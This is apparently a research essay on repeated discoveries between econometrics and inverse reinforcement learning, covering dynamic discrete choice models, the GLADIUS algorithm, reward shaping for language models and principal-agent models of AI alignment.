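| Programs that cooperate with exact copies | Tennenholtz, 2004 | Slepnev, by 2012 | Slepnev, 2012 | 8 at most | 8 |
| Fitted rewards rank answers by average wins | Anderson and colleagues, 2009 | Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023 | Halpern and colleagues, 2026 | 14 | 17 |

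The two versions match more closely in some rows than in others. Amodei and colleagues described a problem like Holmström and Milgrom's but proved nothing about it, while Slepnev proved a theorem that Tennenholtz had already proved.

Publishing the connection between the fields doesn't stop people from repeating the work. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues posted their derivation six years after Ermon's paper and three years after *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey that explained the connection to Rust's work and called for "better cross-fertilization between communities". Rawat and Rust were still recommending cross-fertilisation in 2026.

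People in the field also use "rediscovered" loosely. Kang and colleagues apply it to Cao and colleagues' work on identification, although that work cites Magnac and Thesmar.

The table can't include pairs that nobody has connected yet, so typical delays are probably longer than these. But a long delay may be harmless. Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, so the field did not exist for the first eleven years after Rust's paper.

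### What the delays may have cost

Repeating the proofs probably took little extra work. Slepnev's argument takes a few lines, and Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues would have needed to analyse their traffic data whichever derivation they used.

Repeated work on computing methods may have been a greater loss. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, point out that Ziebart's algorithms, and a successor from 2015, solve a whole decision problem each time they adjust the reward. In 1993, Hotz and Miller had shown economists how to avoid this. But their method needs good estimates of how often people choose each action in every state, which are hard to get for a robot that navigates by camera because it almost never sees the same image twice. Borrowing the method would therefore have helped mainly with small problems.

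The separation may also have delayed warnings and remedies. Ng and Russell knew in 2000 that many rewards fit the same behaviour, but the economists' remedy arrived late in inverse reinforcement learning. The remedy is to assume that the reward is known for one action in each state, which Kang and colleagues call the anchor action. Magnac and Thesmar had analysed this assumption by 2002, but the earliest use in inverse reinforcement learning that Kang and colleagues cite dates from 2020. Without some such assumption, Rawat and Rust note, a self-driving car could learn a reward from city traffic that fails on country roads.

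It is harder to say what an earlier warning about flawed proxies would have changed, because designers can't use Holmström and Milgrom's model to identify what their own reward leaves out.

The separation may also have weakened forecasts. Hanson and Christiano's dispute began in 2019. The model by Bergemann and colleagues, in which a more capable agent can leave its principal worse off, did not appear until 2026. If such a model had appeared earlier, both sides might have argued less about what the literature contained. It would not have settled how much damage to expect, which depends on how biased future AI systems are and how well people can restrain them.

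Lost credibility with economists is even harder to document. Gillian Hadfield joined alignment researchers despite noticing how much they repeated from economics. Other economists may have noticed the same thing and gone back to their own work, but nobody would have recorded that.

Economists also missed work in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton gave temporal-difference learning, a standard way for software to estimate long-run rewards, its modern form in 1988. *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2019) adapted it to economists' choice models 31 years later. The fields were not completely isolated in between, since Rawat and Rust mention estimators from 2009 that also allow reinforcement learning. An economist in 1990 also could not have built the whole 2019 method, because it relies on more recent statistical theory to correct for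 errors in its first stage.

### What independence may have gained

A second derivation can confirm the first, though this matters less in mathematics than in experimental science because anyone can check a proof. The two derivations of the softmax rule were more useful for showing that the formula does not depend on one set of assumptions about behaviour. A researcher who doubts that people receive Gumbel-distributed shocks can still derive the formula from entropy.

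Computer scientists also developed algorithms for much larger problems. With the standard economic method for solving a choice model, the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states takes eight times the work. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. The system improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, and they believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

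Part of this progress came from no longer requiring a single correct reward function. Economists wanted one, so they needed an anchor action and had to solve the equations that link each state's value to the next state's value. Kang and colleagues explain that computer scientists often wanted only to copy an expert, so they accepted any reward that fitted the data and avoided much of that computation.

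Computer scientists might have built the same algorithms if they had started from Rust's paper, since they would have had the same computers and the same interest in robots. But they might have spent longer on problems that economists considered important.

If recent work that combines the two fields produces little, their separation probably did little harm. This is only a rough test, because today's researchers have computing power and statistical methods that earlier ones lacked, so a success now does not prove that the same success was possible in 2000.

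### Learning algorithms in econometrics

To fit a choice model, an economist needs to know what each action leads to, such as the total maintenance a bus will need if its owner keeps the old engine. If *h* is this long-run total and *z* is the part that arises now, then *h* equals *z* plus the discounted average of *h* at the next step. The usual method divides the possible states into cells, estimates the probability of moving between each pair of cells, and solves for *h*. Five variables with 20 levels each make 3.2 million cells.

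Adusumilli and Eckardt instead approximate *h* by a weighted sum of simple functions of the state and action. If φ lists those functions and ω the weights, they choose ω so that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi\,\big(z + \beta\,\varphi'^{\top}\omega - \varphi^{\top}\omega\big)\big] = 0,$$

where φ′ is the value of φ at the next observed step. The term in the inner brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between today's prediction and today's amount plus tomorrow's discounted prediction. The data already show which state came next, so nobody has to estimate the probabilities. A cubic polynomial in five variables has 56 terms, which leaves 56 weights to find for each action.

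In the 2025 version, Adusumilli and Eckardt tested the method on a simulated problem in which firms decide whether to enter a market, with five continuous state variables and seven unknown parameters. Their estimators had about a tenth of the average squared error of estimators that divide the states into cells, so a typical error was about a third as large. More data would not necessarily close that gap, because dividing the states into cells introduces bias. The weighted-sum version was three times faster than a method that works only for a narrower class of models.

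Here an imported idea clearly changed a method. An economist may still need the transition probabilities afterwards to predict behaviour under a new policy. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) applies the same idea to an older econometric simulation method.

Kang and colleagues borrowed from both fields. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a neural network to estimate the value *Q* of each action. The estimates must make the observed choices probable, which is also the aim of behavioural cloning, machine learning's simplest way of copying an expert. For the anchor action, they must also satisfy the equation that links present and future values, a requirement that comes from economics.

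The second requirement is hard to enforce without transition probabilities. Suppose an action earns nothing now and leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, its correct value is 4.5. The observed next state is worth 0 or 9 after discounting, so even the correct value is off by 4.5 every time, giving a squared error of 20.25. An algorithm that minimised only this error would distort its estimates to make the values of the next states more similar. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, uses it to estimate how much of the squared error is unavoidable, and subtracts that part.

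The algorithm is guaranteed to approach the correct values instead of getting stuck at a false solution, provided the network can represent those values. In the best case the theorem covers, quadrupling the data halves the error from limited data, and training for sixteen times as many steps halves the error from limited training. The proof shows that wherever the fitting error is above its minimum, the slope is steep enough for training to keep reducing it.

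Kang and colleagues simulated Rust's bus-engine problem with 1,000 buses over 100 periods each. The error is the average percentage difference between each method's estimated rewards and the true rewards.

| Method | What it knew in advance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | Reward of the anchor action | 0.52% |
| Rust's 1987 method | Form of the reward and exact transition probabilities | 0.71% |
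| SAmQ, which groups similar states | Neither the form of the reward nor the transition probabilities | 1.55% |
| Behavioural cloning | Neither | 72% |
| IQ-Learn, a popular imitation method | Neither | 113% |

The last two rows show how poorly a method can recover rewards when it ignores the economists' equation, although both methods are mainly tools for copying behaviour. On three standard control tasks where the aim was to copy behaviour, cloning did about as well as GLADIUS.

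GLADIUS's narrow win over Rust's method depends on which mileages were tested. More than 99 per cent of the recorded decisions to keep an engine came at the five lowest mileages. At mileage 10, which did not appear in the data, the true reward was −10. GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and Rust's method −10.12. An economist who wants to predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions would therefore prefer Rust's method here, provided its assumptions about the form of the reward are correct.

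GLADIUS has a clearer advantage in large problems. Adding 100 irrelevant variables raised the number of possible states to about 10^130, far too many for Rust's method, but GLADIUS's error was still only 11 per cent. The extra variables had no effect on rewards or mileage, so the algorithm only had to learn to ignore them. A problem in which all 100 variables matter would be much harder.

Zeng and colleagues, who work in engineering departments, removed the nested loops in a different way. Their algorithm improves the agent's policy by one step, adjusts the reward by one step, and repeats, without solving the full decision problem in between. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as many steps. For a complicated reward function, they prove only that the algorithm approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, it approaches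 the best-fitting reward. The proof requires knowing how the environment works or being able to sample from it. They report that the algorithm recovered rewards better than existing methods, and that agents trained on those rewards did better in a new environment.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found a use for the trivial estimator, which sets each reward equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes that action. Although it does not reveal the agent's preferences, it correctly measures the difference in value between any two policies in the same environment.

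The two-state example shows why. The noisy agent goes to B about 57 per cent of the time, so the logarithm of its choice probability is −0.55 for going, −0.86 for staying and 0 in B. If these logarithms are treated as rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9, going is worth −0.55 and staying for ever is worth −8.55. The difference is 8, the same as between the true values of 18 and 10, because the unknown potential cancels. Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to compute valid confidence intervals for such comparisons when flexible machine-learning methods supply the estimates. Inverse reinforcement learning had mostly lacked such intervals, and economists had mostly had them only for models with a fixed form.

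Most of this evidence comes from theorems and simulations, but Rawat and Rust describe one combined model that made predictions about real people. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang studied readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They used a neural network to represent the text and Fu's method from machine learning to separate immediate enjoyment from the value of reading on. That method does not normally work when rewards depend on actions, so they added an assumption from economics that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on. According to Rawat and Rust, the model was fitted to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

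### Economic models in alignment research

Applying ideas from economics to alignment has so far produced smaller and less certain gains. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* starts from a problem in steering language models. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour so that it keeps writing fluently, but the penalty also preserves the original model's biases.

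Suppose the original model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. A user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a moderate penalty, training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power of its reward and then rescales. Rewards that match the user's values raise the neutral share only to 23 per cent, for an average value of 1.23. If the designer instead exaggerates the user's preferences by setting the rewards at 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69 per cent and the average value to 1.69, which serves the user better.

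The paper models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The designer leads by choosing the reward. If rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best choice gives the maximum to every answer worth more than the average value that the steered model will deliver, and 0 to every answer worth less. In the example that average is 1.69, so rewards of 0 and 3 are already the best available with a maximum of 3. The purpose of these rewards is to change behaviour, which is the opposite of potential-based shaping.

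On average, the steered models won or tied more than 66 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. That figure would be more informative without the ties, because a method identical to its rival could tie every time. The game changed the method by leading to a different reward. The paper says it does not explicitly use tools from contract design, so the principal-agent comparison contributes mainly vocabulary.

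*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* borrows more of the economics. At each step of a Markov decision process, a principal offers payments to an agent that has mistaken beliefs about what its actions lead to. The principal works backwards from the last step to find the cheapest payments that make the desired action look best to the agent.

Suppose the manager's hard work also has a 10 per cent chance of winning an industry prize, idling has none, and the manager believes the chance is 50 per cent. If the owner offers a bonus of 20 for the prize, the manager expects to receive 10 on average, which covers the cost of working hard. The owner actually pays 2 on average and keeps 78, more than the 70 they could get if they saw everything. The manager ends up 8 worse off than if they had turned down the job.

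The paper found the same pattern in 20 small random problems. When the principal's and agent's beliefs differed, the principal promised more and paid less, and the agent earned less than it expected. A further algorithm is meant to infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, starting from a list of possibilities. The method is new, but it is of limited use for alignment because it assumes that the principal knows how the world works and the agent doesn't, while the reverse is more worrying with advanced AI.

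An experiment in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* compared telling agents about incentives with changing their resources, using 240 runs of two language models on 60 tasks with checkable answers. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Providing more resources, such as a larger model or more time to think, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost.

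This does not show that the models responded to an incentive, since extra computing would also help a system that ignored its contract. The money may also be better spent on repeated ordinary attempts. If attempts were independent, four ordinary tries at a task would succeed at least once 97 per cent of the time and cost less than one enhanced try. The negative result is more useful because it suggests that describing a reward to a language model is a poor substitute for changing what the model can do or how developers train it.

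### Programmes meant to connect the fields

The most visible result so far is a model by Bergemann and colleagues, supported by a grant from the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. It contributes more than new vocabulary because designers can use it to identify when testing adds nothing, but nobody has yet tried its recommendations on a real system.

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, and a reading group called Mechanism Design for AI Safety has similar aims. A reading group's effects are particularly hard to trace because a member may use an idea years later without mentioning where they learned it.

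Ordinary academic events can also connect the two fields. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain work at a business school, and they presented their paper at a conference on economics and computation and at a summer school for econometricians. They thank John Rust for detailed comments. One conversation at an event like these might have been enough for Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues to learn of Rust's model.
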